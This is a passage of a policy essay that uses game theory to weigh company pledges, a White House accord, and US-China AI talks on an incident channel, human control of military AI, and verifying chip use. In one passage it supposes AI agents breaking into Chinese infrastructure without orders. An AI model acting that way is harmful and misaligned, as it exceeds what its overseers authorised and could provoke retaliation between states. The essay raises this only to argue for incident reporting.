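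The exchange resembles the behaviour of the Zurich students who gave more when others gave more. Anthropic went first, making a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run, and OpenAI followed. Evaluators also produce evidence, so each company may later need less faith in the other. But Altman's pledge covered only evaluators, and agreeing that the industry should slow down doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down.

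On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that it is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Because they signed together, each company learned that the others had heard the same promises, as the passengers in William James's train robbery example would if one of them called on the whole carriage to resist. But the accord adds no penalty for breaking a promise, and if the auditors report only to each company's own board, competitors will learn nothing from the audits.

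A government could change the companies' payoffs by law, as governments did for banks by combining deposit insurance with inspection. Chatham House doubts that governments are ready to do this. The companies have commercial reasons to resist, and regulators lack the staff and computing power to examine advanced models for themselves. When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major companies spend in a week.

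### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States, as China's Commerce Ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

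Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two governments left this out of their written statements (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Trump called minimal safeguards on AI a positive thing. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

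The leaders' meeting was separate from their officials' planned dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. None of these reports confirms that it took place.

The incident channel is the best candidate for an assurance game. If AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure without orders, Washington would want Beijing to know that it hadn't ordered an attack, and Beijing would want to know the truth before it retaliated. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would give such an assurance now. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end of the line.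 If the two sides define incidents differently, one may not report an event because it doesn't consider it an incident, and the other may take the silence for concealment.

Human control of military decisions is harder to classify. If each government thinks letting machines decide is too dangerous, it will keep humans involved whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If speed wins battles, each side has a motive to secretly remove humans from these decisions, and the agreement is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

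Neither agreement restrains the development of more capable AI. Bessent said that the two countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global rules that would "control or stifle" AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead, and calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right, the talks depend less on trust in China than on Trump's belief that America is winning, and might not survive a Chinese breakthrough.

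Small agreements can still be useful, as a friendly greeting is, because they do little harm if the other side breaks them, and they show how it behaves. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, makes a similar point about farm trade in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, saying that easier deals can build mutual trust. Trump's reassurance to Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" is a weaker basis for trust, because neither man will be in charge for ever.

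### Evidence instead of faith

Verification, or checking whether the other side is keeping its promises, gives a government grounds for trust. It also makes cheating less worthwhile, since a government loses much of the advantage if inspectors catch it early.

In the hard version of the game, racing alone is worth 12. Suppose that inspectors have an even chance of discovering a secret programme early enough for the other side to restart its own, so that both end up racing and get 4. The secret racer now expects 8, and the side it deceives expects 2. Restraint is then the better choice if a government is more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the threshold is only about 7%, so even a very suspicious government would hold back. Inspection can therefore work without being perfect, but if the chance of discovery is below 25%, the game is still a prisoner's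 dilemma.

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector counting equipment couldn't tell the difference. They also argue that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) or engineering talent. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments.

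Dodge and Hochberg's own policy of denying China advanced chips faces a similar difficulty, because it works only if the United States can find out where the chips go. They admit that enforcement is imperfect, citing three men whom Singapore charged in 2025 over servers that allegedly went somewhere other than the declared destination. If governments learn to track chips well enough to withhold them, they will also be better able to count them for a treaty. Counting chips could limit how large a model a country trains, but not what it does with the model afterwards. Verification is therefore more promising for limits on very large training runs than for a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor that promise.

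Chatham House raises the political obstacle that China can't accept outsiders examining its confidential model weights and training methods. Inspectors who only counted chips or measured electricity use wouldn't need to see either, but they would learn less, and a government might still refuse to let them in.

Detection also has to have consequences. Dodge and Hochberg cite the Treaty of Versailles as a warning against trusting promises to disarm, but by their own account the other parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing. Better inspection wouldn't have helped, because they lacked the will to act. In the example, a 50% chance of discovery helps only because the deceived side restarts its programme. If it did nothing, cheating would be worth the full 12.

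One Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, seems to recognise this. It says that the incident channel can't remain a verbal agreement, and that the two sides need to settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. Such rules would let each side's record build up as evidence. Without them, a government that heard nothing for a year couldn't tell whether there had been no incidents or the other side hadn't reported them.

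Misplaced trust may do more harm than the example's payoff of 0 implies. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control treaties stopped the United States from learning about the weapons the treaties covered, while a cheating adversary went on learning. A government that held back from building advanced AI might likewise find it harder to recognise or defend against a secret system. But if both governments race because neither trusts the other, and one builds a system it can't control, the victims will include people in countries that had no say.

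### How the belief fares on the five tests

The belief that coordination will hold could help make itself true, so it may pass the first test, unlike the belief that alignment methods exist. But this can happen only in an assurance game, and only if the leaders on both sides share the belief. An adviser's private hope changes nothing unless it reaches a decision-maker, and an American president's confidence changes Beijing's behaviour only if Beijing knows about it and responds in kind.

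There is little independent evidence that coordination on AI depends on policymakers believing it will hold. Volunteers in experiments repaid trust more often when they thought someone expected them to, but they were playing for a few pounds and weren't officials who answer to a party or an army. The evidence on the effects of talking about an AI race is mostly arguments and anecdotes.

Policymakers can reasonably be more confident in the incident channel than in limits on development. Both governments have something to lose if the channel fails, and they have publicly agreed to set it up. They have not yet agreed to any limits on development that anybody could trust. A policymaker who took the November summit as a sign that the two countries would slow down together would be engaging in wishful thinking.

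To pass the fourth test, a government has to keep its hopes from influencing decisions they don't improve. It can negotiate as though agreement were possible while it protects its companies' model weights from theft, funds better ways of tracking chips, and plans for the talks to collapse. These precautions needn't offend the other side, which can sensibly take the same ones. But threatening to race at the first disagreement would lower the trust an agreement depends on.

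Governments can prepare for contrary evidence by deciding in advance what would change their minds. If Washington and Beijing agreed in writing to report serious incidents within, say, three days, a concealed incident would count against the arrangement even if their leaders were on good terms. Pessimists should do the same. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocratic countries at essentially zero. If the United States acts on that estimate and refuses every agreement, China will have no chance to keep or break one, and the estimate will look as sound in ten years as it does now. Like Marc, who handed in blank homework because he was sure he would fail, the United States would have made sure that nothing could prove it wrong. A modest agreement with a clear reporting rule would test the pessimists' view at little risk.
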